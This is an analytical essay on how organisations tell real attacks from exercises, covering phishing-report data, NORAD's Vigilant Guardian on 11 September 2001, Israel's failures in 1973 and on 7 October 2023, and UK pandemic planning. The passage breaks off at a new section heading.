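If one employee reports a phishing email quickly, the security team can remove the copies from everyone else's inbox, so a company does not need every employee to recognise an attack. During the 15-month trial, about 21,000 employees had a button in their email program for reporting phishing emails.

Participants reported only about 9% of the simulated emails they received. About a tenth of those reports came within five minutes, and 30 to 40% came within half an hour. If each recipient has a probability p of reporting an email within a given time, and people decide independently, the chance that at least one of n recipients reports it is

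P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that any one recipient reports the email within five minutes, p, is about 0.9%. The chance that at least one person has reported it by then is about 60% with 100 recipients and about 99% with 500. Within half an hour, it is about 96% even with 100. People who are individually poor at detecting phishing can therefore be very good at it as a group. Real attacks may be harder to spot than the company's own fakes, which would lower all of these figures.

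Reports made with the button are also the best evidence about real attacks. In the last five months of the trial, employees reported real phishing 918 times. From these reports, Lain and colleagues identified 252 large campaigns, totalling 28,830 emails. Nobody at the company had written these emails or rehearsed them with staff.

Many of the reports were false alarms. Lain and colleagues put the accuracy of reports at 68%, but that figure appears to include reports of the company's own simulated phishing emails. Of 7,191 reports of other mail, about half concerned harmless messages and a third spam or unwanted newsletters. The false alarms were easy to tolerate because software sorted the reports and left only about 1.5 a day for a person to judge. Over the 15 months, the harmless messages came to about one for every six employees. Reporting did not decline in that time, and employees who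 were told they had caught something went on to report more.

It is much less clear whether the simulations themselves improved reporting. Participants in the trial reported about 23 non-simulated emails per 100 people. Another 6,300 employees who had the button but were not in the trial reported about 65 per 100. Lain and colleagues do not treat this as a comparison, and the second group may have had different jobs or received more email. But it would be worth testing whether employees who spend effort reporting fakes report fewer real attacks.

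Punishing people for failing simulated tests could also make them report fewer incidents. CREST's *Phishing your staff*, from a British centre for security research, warns that fear of punishment can stop people from reporting. In the 15-month trial, 6% of the untrained employees who fell for a simulated email reported it straight afterwards. In a real attack, such a report would tell the security team which account to lock.

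## Can a real attack be taken for part of an exercise?

An employee who dismisses a real phishing email as another company test may lose a password, but people can die if military staff mistake a real air attack for part of an exercise. The best record of military staff having to tell a real attack from an exercise comes from 11 September 2001, because tape recorders were running.

The staff worked for the Northeast Air Defense Sector (NEADS) in Rome, New York. NEADS was part of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), through which the United States and Canada guard their airspace together. NEADS was several days into Vigilant Guardian, a regular NORAD exercise in preparing for war. Miles Kara, who later served on the staff of the official inquiry into the attacks, has reconstructed the exercise from the recordings. According to his *Exercise Vigilant Guardian 01; a summation*,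 the last event of the night ended at 4:30 a.m., and the morning shift was in place and waiting for the next one.

### The call from Boston

At 8:37:52 a.m. Boston Center, a regional air traffic control centre of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), telephoned NEADS to report that a hijacked aircraft was heading for New York and to ask for fighters. The man at NEADS replied, "Is this real-world or exercise?", according to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. The caller told him that it was neither an exercise nor a test.

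The man who asked was Technical Sergeant Jeremy Powell. *Team Collaboration of the Northeast Air Defense Sector and Federal Aviation Administration* (Socias, 2008), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, includes a transcript of what people around him said. One technician asked whether that was real-world, and another told her it was. The first said "Cool" and asked where the plane was. She was soon on the phone to Boston Center, asking for the flight number, the type of aircraft and its position. In the nine minutes before the plane, American Airlines Flight 11, hit the World Trade Center, nobody on that channel asked again whether the hijacking was real.

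Powell had a good reason to ask. Kara found that the people running Vigilant Guardian had made exercise calls to NEADS while posing as a military specialist at Boston Center, so a real call from Boston might sound like part of the exercise.

Colonel Robert Marr, who commanded NEADS, also wondered whether the hijacking was part of the exercise until somebody told him it was real, according to Scott's article *Exercise Jump-Starts Response to Attacks* in the trade magazine *Aviation Week & Space Technology*. Major Kevin Nasypany, who ran the operations floor, was out of the room when the call came. Some minutes later he told a colleague, "I knew that was an exercise", apparently describing what he had thought when he heard the commotion.

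### Confusion, or a few seconds' doubt?

Nasypany's remark appears in a transcript of another channel, which Donaldson and Johnson (2008) print in full in *Validating a Model of Team Collaboration*. They write that the exercise, which included hijackings, "distracted the team" from forming a picture of what was really happening, and that Nasypany's absence left the first decisions to less experienced people.

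Donaldson and Johnson's thesis gives little support for the claim about distraction. They were testing a general model of teamwork, and sorted 2,338 remarks by the kind of thinking each represented. They had no category for doubt about the exercise, so their statistics can't show how much of it there was. Socias did the same with 1,221 remarks from Powell's channel and found that half were questions and answers about the task at hand. He puts this down to people trying to understand an attack unlike any they had seen. Even on a day with no exercise, staff would have had to ask where the plane was.

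Kara argues that the exercise did not interfere. In *Training, Exercises, and War Games* (2009), he writes that Boston's answer to Powell settled the matter "in seconds". Kara worked on the congressional inquiry that preceded the 9/11 Commission, and for the Commission he compiled what its staff knew about NORAD's exercises. He knows the recordings far better than most people, but he is defending the findings of inquiries he worked on.

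A reader challenged Kara with several quotations from NEADS staff. In one, Marr has just heard that the hijacking is real and still thinks of it as an interesting start to the exercise. Kara replied that such remarks were sporadic and did not detract from the work on the floor.

The tapes mostly support him. At about 8:44 a technician who was moving staff over to the search for the plane said the exercise would have to go on hold. Seconds earlier somebody had remarked that he had never seen so much real-world activity during an exercise. Kara's *Exercise Vigilant Guardian; a post script* attributes the remark about real-world activity to Major James Fox, who was directing the fighters, while Donaldson and Johnson's transcript attributes it to a sergeant. Both comments show that the speakers had already distinguished the real event from the exercise. But the tapes did not record Marr, so they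 don't show how long he remained in doubt, and the quotation about him is second-hand.

### Did the doubt delay the fighters?

The times in this table come from the Commission's report and the two transcripts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:14 | American 11 stops answering its controller |
| 8:21 | Its transponder, which broadcasts the plane's identity and altitude, goes off |
| 8:25 | The controller hears a hijacker on the radio and realises what has happened |
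| 8:37:52 | Boston Center phones NEADS, and Powell asks his question |
| 8:41 | NEADS has two F-15 fighters at Otis, a base in Massachusetts, at battle stations |
| 8:45 | Fox says he does not know where to send them |
| 8:46 | The order to take off goes out, and American 11 hits the North Tower |
| 8:53 | The fighters are in the air |

About eight minutes passed between Boston's call and the order to take off. In that time, Marr phoned his superior, Major General Larry Arnold, for permission, and Arnold told him to go ahead and get clearance later. Technicians meanwhile tried to find the plane. Its transponder was off, so they had to look for a plain radar echo among thousands of others, and Boston could give them only a rough position.

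Doubt may have taken up some of the eight minutes. Each man had to be convinced before the next one heard, so if Powell, Marr and Arnold had each lost ten seconds to doubt (an invented figure), the total delay would have been half a minute. By comparison, 13 minutes passed between the controller realising that he had a hijacking and anyone telling the military. The FAA's procedure was to pass such news up through its own headquarters and the Pentagon, and NEADS heard when it did only because Boston Center ignored the procedure and phoned directly. According to a history on a US Department of Defense website, the response depended perhaps most on communication within and between the FAA and the air defenders.

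Even if nobody had doubted that the hijacking was real, the fighters could not have reached American 11. They took off about seven minutes after the order. If the order had gone out the moment Boston called, they would have taken off at about 8:45, roughly a minute before the plane hit the North Tower, 153 miles away. They might have reached New York shortly before United Airlines Flight 175 hit the South Tower at 9:03, but NEADS did not learn of that hijacking until about the moment of impact. The pilots would have had no target and no authority to shoot down an airliner.

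The exercise may even have saved time. Scott reports that it had put senior officers at their posts across NORAD, including the general at headquarters who approved the launch, and he calls it a "serendipitous enabler" of a fast response. Kara agrees that it helped on balance. That morning, a captain at NEADS said it was hard to imagine coping with an ordinary day's staffing. These judgements come largely from people who had planned or taken part in the exercise, and we can't know how the response would have gone without it. Still, a full operations room was a clear advantage that outweighed a few seconds' doubt.

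The exercise did intrude once, at about 9:30, when simulated radar tracks apparently began to appear on the screens at NEADS while staff were hunting for real aircraft. Someone whose voice Kara takes to be Nasypany's told everybody to turn off their "sim switches", and they did so in under ten seconds. American Airlines Flight 77 hit the Pentagon seven minutes later. If nobody had recognised the tracks as simulated, staff might have wasted those minutes on planes that did not exist.

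### Looking outward

NORAD's assumptions about where an attack would come from probably mattered much more than any doubt about whether the attack was part of Vigilant Guardian. Its formal mission covered threats from inside and outside the continent, but the United States and Canada had created it to stop Soviet bombers, and it came to define its job as defence against attack from abroad. By 2001 it had seven alert bases left in the United States, down from a Cold War high of 26. NEADS could call on two of the seven, with four fighters in all. Scott describes radars around the edge of the country that faced out to sea, with very few inland radars feeding the screens at NEADS.

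Vigilant Guardian followed the same pattern. According to Kara's summary, staff concentrated on aircraft approaching the identification zone off the coast. They routinely dropped tracks over land, and they treated any commercial flight that had taken off inside the country with its transponder on as friendly by definition.

The exercise included threats other than bombers. In one event, asylum seekers hijacked a Cuban airliner and asked to go to New York. In another, terrorists threatened to blow up a plane over the city. In a third, a rogue American fighter pilot had shot down his wingman and was harassing airliners. NEADS practised receiving and then losing permission to shoot him down. None of these events involved hijackers who took over an airliner inside the United States, made it hard to find and flew it into a building.

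The Commission found that NORAD had held exercises in which terrorists used an aircraft as a weapon, mostly to deliver a weapon of mass destruction. But the planners assumed that the plane would come from abroad, which would leave time to identify it and send up fighters. The FAA and NORAD's joint procedure for hijackings was also based on the assumptions that the plane would be easy to identify, that there would be time to go through the chain of command, and that the hijackers would not want to crash.

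This narrowed what the exercises could teach. Kara describes how NEADS repeatedly practised interceptions. Technicians marked a target and had two or five minutes to identify it. If they could not, the commander sent fighters and a controller steered the fighters to the target. The procedure worked well when there was a target on the screen, but on 11 September the staff had no track of American 11. Nobody had rehearsed direct contact between Marr and Benedict Sliney, who ran the FAA's national command centre and could have helped Marr find a track. According to Kara, neither man knew the other existed.

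The exercises were only partly to blame for this. The radars, the bases and the hijacking procedure would have been the same if NORAD had never run Vigilant Guardian. Its planners adopted assumptions that NORAD already had. But they missed a chance, because an exercise in which an airliner vanished from radar over upstate New York would have exposed the weakness within hours.

### How much doubt is reasonable?

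Powell's question can be the right response during an exercise, even though it may look like a dangerous hesitation. Suppose staff can expect 50 exercise inputs for every real event (an invented ratio). Then an alarm they know nothing else about has a 1 in 51 chance of being real, or about 2%.

Most exercises therefore label their inputs, for example by having callers begin and end with the word "exercise". Suppose there are 20 real events for every 1,000 exercise inputs. Suppose also that 95% of exercise inputs carry the label, and that 5% of real calls do too, because callers who have been taking part all morning say the word out of habit.

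| | Exercise inputs | Real events | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| With the exercise label | 950 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Without the label | 50 | 19 | 28% |

An alarm without a label is 14 times as likely to be real as an alarm picked at random, but 72% of unlabelled alarms are part of the exercise. Ignoring one would still be foolish, since asking whether it is real takes a few seconds and sending two pilots to their cockpits takes little more.

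The same result comes from a general rule:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the alarm is real ÷ chance of it if the alarm is an exercise)

The odds that a caller is real start at 1 to 50. A real caller is 19 times as likely as an exercise caller to give no label (95% against 5%), so a missing label raises the odds to 19 to 50, a probability of 28%. An organisation can therefore raise this probability by strengthening its evidence or by starting from higher odds.

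Stricter labelling would leave fewer exercise inputs unlabelled. If 99% of them carried the label instead of 95%, only 10 would arrive without one for every 19 unlabelled real events, and an unlabelled alarm would have a 66% chance of being real. But staff will almost certainly ignore the one real event in 20 that is labelled as an exercise by mistake, so they need a way to override a label when what they hear does not fit the exercise.

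Asking the caller helps even more, provided that exercise callers answer honestly. If 99% of real callers confirm that the event is real, and 2% of exercise callers wrongly do so too, one question raises the chance that the event is real from 28% to about 95%. If exercise callers have orders to stay in character whatever they are asked, the answer "this is real" provides no information and the chance stays at 28%. A code word that exercise callers must never use also distinguishes real calls from exercise calls, and it works even when nobody thinks to ask.

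Authentication means checking who is calling, for instance by ringing back on a known number. This would have exposed an exercise caller posing as Boston Center, but it would not have helped if the real Boston Center had been taking part in the exercise. Staff therefore also need to ask whether the call is real or part of the exercise.

A stop-exercise rule improves the starting odds that an alarm is real, because it cuts the number of exercise inputs. If an order to stop prevents 49 of every 50 exercise inputs, one is left for each real event, and an unlabelled alarm has a 95% chance of being real. Like FEMA's process for halting exercises, such a rule works only once somebody has recognised a real event, so it protects mainly against confusion about later ones. At about 10:11 on 11 September, NORAD told NEADS to end all exercise inputs. This was more than an hour and a half after Boston's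 call and eight minutes after the last of the four planes had crashed. The delay did little harm because no exercise messages had arrived in the meantime, which was partly luck.

An enemy can also deliberately lower the starting odds that a warning is real by holding repeated drills near a border, which teaches the people watching to expect another drill. Developers who run simulated attacks on AI systems have to keep real incidents from going unnoticed among the simulated ones.

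### When an exercise looks like an attack

Labels also matter for the opposite mistake, taking simulated material for a real attack. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado and at other American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack in progress. Officers convened an emergency conference and fighters took off. Within minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles, and found no sign of any.

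The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in 1981 that data from a test scenario had entered the live warning computers by mistake. The simulated missiles appeared on screen just as real ones would have, with nothing to mark them as a test. Because the warning came from computers, the staff on duty had no caller to ask whether it was an exercise.

Afterwards NORAD set up a separate facility so that it could test software away from its live missile-warning system. This is a better safeguard than a label, because simulated data cannot mislead people if it cannot reach their screens. NEADS had no such separation in 2001. Its screens could show exercise tracks and real ones together, and keeping them apart depended on somebody remembering to use the switch.

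In 1979, the officers avoided mistaking a test for an attack by checking evidence that the test had not affected. A real attack of that size would almost certainly have shown up on the satellites and radars, so the lack of any detection outweighed even a very convincing display. Evidence from outside an exercise can also show that an attack is real. At NEADS on the morning of 11 September 2001, an airman ran out of the computer maintenance room to say that CNN was reporting a plane had hit the World Trade Center, and no exercise planner could have arranged that report.

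## Did a rehearsed scenario hide the attack of 7 October 2023?

In both 1973 and 2023, Israeli officers failed to tell a real attack from an enemy's exercise, whereas the staff at NEADS had to tell a real attack from their own exercise.

### Egypt's exercises in 1973

In the autumn of 1973 Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal, opposite the Israeli forces in Sinai. Israeli military intelligence thought this was another of the large exercises Egypt regularly held there. On 6 October Egypt and Syria attacked.

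Israeli officers read the build-up this way because of an assumption that became known as "the concept". Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, describe it as the belief that Egypt would not try to retake Sinai until it had the air power to support a ground offensive, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. This belief rested on an Israeli idea of what winning meant, but the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, only needed to hold some ground for a few days, until the superpowers stepped in and made both sides negotiate (Brookings, *The fog of certainty*, 2017).

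The concept had also been right before. That spring, the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, had put forces on alert over an earlier Egyptian build-up that military intelligence thought harmless, and no attack came. Such experiences lead to false-alarm fatigue, in which each false alarm makes people less willing to believe the next warning.

It is reasonable for analysts to expect an attack somewhat less after several build-ups have passed without one. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst starts out thinking that one build-up in four ends in an attack, and holds this view about as firmly as if they had seen four build-ups, one of which ended in an attack. After six more build-ups without an attack, their tally is one attack in ten build-ups, so they should put the chance that the next one ends in an attack at 10%.

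An army can accept that lower figure and still respond every time. Raising the alert makes sense whenever

chance of attack × loss the alert would prevent > cost of the alert

If the loss is 50 times the cost, the army should act on any chance above 2%, and 10% is well above that. Elazar did something similar on 5 October 1973. He put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, although the head of military intelligence thought war extremely unlikely, according to INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*. These precautions were not enough, partly because he overestimated how well the regular army could hold out until the reserves arrived.

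The tally also misleads if the enemy holds exercises to lull the people watching. The enemy's troops also improve with every exercise, so the tenth is more dangerous than the first.

The defender's own exercises cause none of this harm. People watching an enemy's exercise cannot label its messages or order it to stop, but they can see what the enemy is learning to do.

### Dozens of attackers or thousands

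At 6:29 a.m. on Saturday 7 October 2023, Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The Israeli army had obtained a copy of the plan more than a year earlier.

The Israeli army had prepared for a much smaller attack. Armies commonly choose a reference scenario, a version of a threat on which they base their plans, forces and exercises. ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* describes the most extreme scenario that Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza border, had prepared for a surprise attack. The table compares it with the Hamas plan, as Israel National News reports it from the army's inquiries of February 2025, and with the attack itself, as JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* describes it.

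| | Reference scenario | Hamas's plan | The attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Several dozen | About 4,000 | About 5,500 |
| Ways in | Six to eight infiltration points | Many points at once | 114 breaches in the fence |

Attackers can cut a fence several times in one place, so the figures for ways in are not quite comparable, but the numbers of attackers are. In November 2022 the army assumed that Hamas could send about 70 people. Hamas sent nearly 80 times as many, which is more than any ordinary safety margin would cover.

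Israel had known the outline of the plan since 2018. In May 2022 military intelligence obtained a more detailed version of about 40 pages and code-named it Jericho Wall. According to Hanauer and Connell, whose account of 2023 relies heavily on press reports, the plan called for an attack on a Jewish holiday or a sabbath (7 October was both), with drones first knocking out cameras and communications. The heads of military intelligence and Southern Command saw it that month. In July the Gaza Division's intelligence officer told senior commanders that such an invasion was the gravest threat their forces faced.

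Interest in the plan then faded. The army's Operations Directorate discussed it only twice in 2022, ynet reports. That November, only one of the roughly 60 pages in a Southern Command document dealt with a large above-ground assault, which the document called a "raid" instead of an "invasion". Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, learned that the plan existed only after the war had begun.

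Most senior officers who discussed Jericho Wall thought it described the force Hamas hoped to build one day. Some of them did not know that Israel had found the core of the plan in 2018, and ynet's sources think Southern Command might have asked for more troops if its commanders had known. This seems plausible, because a plan that an enemy has worked on for five years is better evidence of intent than one that has just turned up.

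The reference scenario and the disbelief reinforced each other. Officers thought Hamas could send a few dozen fighters, so they prepared for a few dozen, and an attack plan with 4,000 then looked like fantasy. They needed fresh evidence of what Hamas could do, but the army had largely stopped looking for it. Hanauer and Connell report that after Hamas fired 4,300 rockets in 11 days in May 2021, military intelligence shifted its focus to rockets and left three people in the Gaza Division to study Hamas's ground forces.

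A senior official quoted by ynet said that the General Staff had defined Hamas as a "terror army" a few years earlier, but that the army still planned as if it faced a terrorist organisation.

### What V reported

Some of the fresh evidence came from Hamas's training. In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, reported that several battalions of Hamas's elite force were drilling twice a week, apparently to seize villages across the border. The Israeli press calls her V. The battalions' activities matched Jericho Wall, and she wrote that they were preparing for a real attack. Several colleagues agreed with her.

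On 1 October 2026 Israel's High Court allowed the press to name Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer at the time of the attack, as the officer who rejected the analyst's warnings. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*, which calls the analyst W., reports that he told her this was a "completely imaginary scenario". Hanauer and Connell quote a fuller version of a superior's reply, in which the superior wanted to separate what Hamas was doing for show from what was realistic.

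That reply conflates Hamas's ability to carry out the attack with its intent to do so. Drills are weak evidence of intent, because Hamas might have trained in much the same way to impress people in Gaza as to invade Israel. But fighters who practise seizing a village twice a week become more able to do it, so V's reports were strong evidence that the scenario was not imaginary, even for somebody who was sure that Hamas did not want a war.

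The sentries who watched the border through cameras, most of them young women, saw the drills too. They reported that Hamas was practising on replicas of villages, observation posts and a tank, and that more and more people were taking part. One superior told them that the men at the fence were farmers. A senior commander threatened a sentry with a court martial if she went on talking about "nonsense".

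In late September or early October V wrote again, warning that Hamas forces had practised the plan and could carry it out when ordered. Amidror thought a raid unlikely and put off the discussion until after the festival of Sukkot. Participants in a Southern Command discussion, which may have been the same one, suggested returning to the plan "after the holidays". Brigadier General Amit Saar, who headed military intelligence's research division, says he had drafted a letter warning the prime minister that Israel's enemies thought it a good time to attack. He meant to send it after Simchat Torah, the holiday that fell on 7 October. Hamas's plan specified a holiday or a sabbath, so waiting until after the holidays meant waiting through some of the likeliest dates for the attack.

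JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026) reports that the army's new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave V a certificate of appreciation in October 2026. Her warnings are easy to admire in hindsight, but a fair judgement of her superiors would also need to count the warnings that came to nothing. False-alarm fatigue is harder to blame than in 1973, however. Investigators now think that Hamas came close to launching the plan around the spring holidays of both 2022 and 2023, but Israeli intelligence noticed neither occasion at the time, so neither caused a false alarm. Officers may instead have grown used to seeing Hamas train.

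### The night before

The first signs came at about 9 p.m. on 6 October. JNS lists preparations for rocket fire, Hamas members entering tunnels, and the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards inside Gaza, which would make attackers' phones more reliable in Israel. The army's head of operations asked whether this was a drill or an attack, and nobody could tell him. But Hamas had activated such cards during earlier exercises, and Hanauer and Connell report that senior officers concluded Hamas was holding another.

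Hamas would probably have activated the SIM cards before a large exercise as well as before an attack, so the activation alone could not show which was coming. An officer who already thinks Hamas is deterred will then conclude that it is an exercise.

The officers could have acted without settling the question. Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, whose battalion was among the first to respond, said later that with an hour's warning he could have alerted the villages' security squads, blocked the roads and got his fighters outside with their equipment. The burden of these steps was very small compared with the loss they might have prevented, so by the rule that justified Elazar's alert, even a small chance of an attack was reason enough to take them.

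Israel National News relayed findings published by the television station Channel 12, which appear to come from the army's second inquiry into the Operations Division's role. (The army had thrown out the first.) According to these findings, at 3:30 a.m. Major General Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, told senior officers that a surprise raid was one possibility. He wanted to raise readiness without moving tanks or launching aircraft, in case that provoked Hamas. Halevi took the same position. A summary of orders at 4:30 also stressed the need to protect sensitive intelligence sources. Neither concern ruled out quietly waking and arming the soldiers at the border.

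In that night's calls, Halevi focused on the possibility of an underground attack and asked for an immediate check of the border barrier. After the attack began, his first question to the Gaza Division's commander was about a possible tunnel, but Hamas did not use tunnels in the assault.

Hamas members had been going into tunnels that evening, so he had a reason to ask, even if he seems to have been looking for the threat he expected while a different one came over the fence. He also wanted the sea watched more closely, and he told military intelligence to recheck its information without assuming that Hamas did not want war. He had never heard of Jericho Wall, so he could not match the signs to it.

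If the army was fixated on tunnels, the 2014 war is enough to explain why, though exercises may have helped keep its attention there. Hamas made extensive use of tunnels under the border that year, and Israel's state comptroller found that the army had been poorly prepared for them. Amos Malka, a former head of military intelligence, thinks the security forces then concentrated on tunnels too much.

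### What the soldiers had practised

The clearest account of what soldiers on the border drilled covers one outpost, Paga, whose main task was to defend the kibbutz (a collective village) of Be'eri. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF probe* reports the findings, which the army released on 24 September 2026. The soldiers at Paga had mostly dealt with disturbances at the fence, and this affected their training. They had not drilled for a surprise attack along the whole border, or for a raid on the outpost or Be'eri. On 7 October the attackers killed 22 soldiers at Paga, took two more hostage and went on into the kibbutz.

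These soldiers had practised for crowds because they faced crowds every day, and they would have faced them even without the drills. They had not rehearsed one kind of invasion so often that they failed to see another. Their main difficulty that morning was fighting off the attack, since nobody needed training to recognise it once hundreds of armed men were coming through the fence.

The drills could have hidden the attack only if they influenced the intelligence officers and generals who judged the warnings. The inquiries attribute those people's mistakes to what they believed about Hamas. The order of events also suggests that the drills reflected an existing belief. Senior officers thought that Hamas wanted quiet and could carry out only a small raid. They chose scenarios to match, and soldiers at the fence trained for the kinds of incidents they already faced every week.

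The drills could still have strengthened the belief, because a commander who had watched his troops cope well with crowds and small incursions might have felt surer that the division could hold. The findings from one outpost cannot show whether that happened.

The better-founded complaint is that the army seems never to have held an exercise based on Jericho Wall. Hanauer and Connell point out that analysts could have played the plan out as a war game to test whether it really was beyond Hamas's abilities. They could have done this without believing that Hamas intended to attack. Playing it with 4,000 attackers would quickly have shown them how few soldiers stood behind the fence. Senior officers could still have explained the result away, as the umpires did after the mock carrier raid on Pearl Harbor in 1932, but they would have known the numbers on each side.

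### Deterrence, the fence and other fronts

The army's investigators put most of the blame on the belief that Hamas did not want a war. *‘Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness’* (Lappin, 2025) summarises a review by a panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman, which examined 25 of the army's own inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. The panel found that the surprise did not come from a lack of information. It identified six main causes, including a false picture of Hamas and a failure to deal with Jericho Wall.

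The belief in deterrence grew stronger after the war of May 2021. Israel thought it had hurt Hamas badly enough to keep it quiet, while Hamas thought it had won. Krämer (2025) reports in *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* that the army's inquiry found nobody had discussed the question "what if we're wrong?"

Another retired general, Roni Numa, has led a separate inquiry into how the army handled Jericho Wall. In his first public remarks about it, which Israel National News reported in July 2026, he said the army had failed to realise that it did not understand Hamas. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's Arabic report *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس* gives his team's preliminary findings, which trace the belief in deterrence through the terms of three chiefs of staff. In 2018 planners were told to study the threat of such an attack, but no serious preparations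 followed.

The army also drew confidence from the fence, which Israel had finished in 2021 at a cost of about 1.5 billion dollars. It had sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. Its designers meant it to control demonstrations and hinder small incursions, roughly the scale of attack in the army's reference scenario. The army came to trust it for much more than that, even while reducing the number of troops behind it. On 7 October, Hamas cut the power to the sensors or destroyed them.

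Commanders also gave Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank priority over Gaza, and moved people and equipment to match. In 2021 Unit 8200 cut the staff who covered Gaza and stopped collecting intelligence there at night and at weekends; the attack came early on a Saturday morning.

These causes are hard to separate, because an army that thinks one enemy is deterred will naturally move its analysts to another. The belief in deterrence probably explains the most, since it came before the other causes or made them look sensible. But it does not fully explain the last few hours, because by 3:30 a.m. Finkelman had accepted that a raid might be coming. A discreet increase in readiness was a fairly proportionate response for officers who pictured a few dozen attackers, but it would have been absurd if they had pictured 4,000. The small reference scenario probably did the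 most harm at that point, and it could have done so even if nobody had ever rehearsed it.

The army's inquiries covered only the army. Israel National News reports that the Turgeman panel did not examine dealings between the military and political leaders. If ministers encouraged the belief in deterrence, the inquiries' findings would understate their part in it.

### The official doubters

Israel had tried to guard against this mistake. After the 1973 war, a state inquiry called the Agranat Commission recommended that someone inside military intelligence challenge its assessments. This led to the devil's-advocate unit, which by 2023 consisted of one civilian and a few reservists.

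The unit did its job by directly contradicting the official view, but this had no visible effect. Its head argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation with Israel because Hamas had noticed deep changes in the strategic situation. He made this case in writing to senior officials on 21 and 26 September 2023, repeated it in a speech to an intelligence meeting on the 26th, and presented it to the head of military intelligence the next day.

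Hanauer and Connell think the unit's isolation helped its staff think differently from other analysts, but also meant that their papers reached senior officials without the context of ordinary intelligence reports. They also doubt that a larger staff would have persuaded leaders who did not want to be persuaded. The experiments on appointed critics suggest that leaders may have discounted the warning because it came from a man whose job was to object. Leaders may also have grown tired of false alarms, since a unit that argues against every firm consensus will usually be wrong. Without a record of the unit's earlier warnings, nobody can say how much weight this one deserved.

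The warning also described a smaller attack than the one that came. The unit's head said afterwards that he had imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". He doubted that Hamas was deterred but does not seem to have questioned the army's view of what Hamas could do, so a general who fully believed him could still have prepared for only a few dozen attackers.

Southern Command had meanwhile begun to take Jericho Wall more seriously, and in the weeks before the attack red teams started to re-examine the army's assumptions about Hamas and about the mass protests at the fence. They reported at the end of September and, according to ynet, largely agreed with the prevailing view that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, was being pragmatic and did not want an escalation. Their next conclusions were due in November. Investigators later found that the protests had given Hamas cover for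 placing explosives along the barrier.

Within about ten days, senior officers could hear a warning from their permanent critic and reassurance from their red teams. Anybody who preferred the reassurance could say that the army had checked. Nobody has shown that an officer relied on the red teams in this way, and the belief the teams endorsed was already years old. Even so, the red teams are the closest thing in the record of 7 October to a harmful exercise, and the harm would have been false reassurance.

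The red teams' question was difficult because almost everything Hamas did could fit either a wish for quiet or a plan to attack. Hanauer and Connell describe a technique called "What If?" that leaves intentions aside. Analysts assume the surprise has already happened, then work backwards to list what they would have seen beforehand. For Jericho Wall, that list would have included drones flying along the fence and large units practising the capture of villages. V and the sentries had already reported both, but nobody had ordered analysts to look for signs that Hamas was starting to carry out the plan.

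## What happened when the emergency was not the one rehearsed?

The Israeli army seems never to have rehearsed the attack that came on 7 October 2023, so its record cannot show how much a rehearsal would have helped. Two British emergencies allow a better comparison. Before Covid-19, the government's pandemic plans assumed influenza. Before a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena in May 2017, the local police had taken part in two exercises, one simulating bombers and gunmen in a shopping centre and the other a terrorist attack in the same foyer where the bomb later went off. Both responses went badly, even though the Manchester attack was close to what the police had rehearsed, which suggests that differences between the event and the rehearsal are not the main reason responses fail.

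### Two diseases on a list

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic, concludes that the United Kingdom "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The mistake began with the Cabinet Office's regular assessments of the civil emergencies the country might face. For each kind of emergency, the Cabinet Office wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version for planners to work from, much like the Israeli army's reference scenario. From 2005 until just before Covid-19, these assessments put pandemic influenza at the top and contained only one other scenario for an infectious disease in humans.

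| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: other casualties | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: other casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | Half the population | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |

The figures for other diseases came from SARS, a coronavirus disease that broke out in 2002 and 2003. The planners had therefore considered a coronavirus, but only one that caused a small outbreak. Their expert advisory committee had said that an outbreak of that kind was likely, and that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. The Department of Health based its scenario on SARS alone, which Hallett calls a significant error. Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

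A rough calculation shows why the figure of 200 deaths mattered. Officials put the yearly chance of an influenza pandemic at 3%, because there had been three in the twentieth century. With 750,000 deaths each time, that averages 22,500 deaths a year. A new disease that kills 200 people averages only 20 deaths a year, even if the yearly chance of an outbreak is as high as 10% (an invented figure). If planners had allowed for a coronavirus that killed 200,000, the average would have been 2,000 a year even at a 1% chance (also invented). Influenza would still have come first, as Hallett thinks it should, but a coronavirus would have justified a serious plan, when on the lower figure it hardly justified one at all.

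Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments, told the inquiry that working with multiple pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than she had. That is a fair reason for not planning for everything, but a weaker defence of this gap, because one extra scenario, for a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza, would have filled it.

### From the list to the strategy

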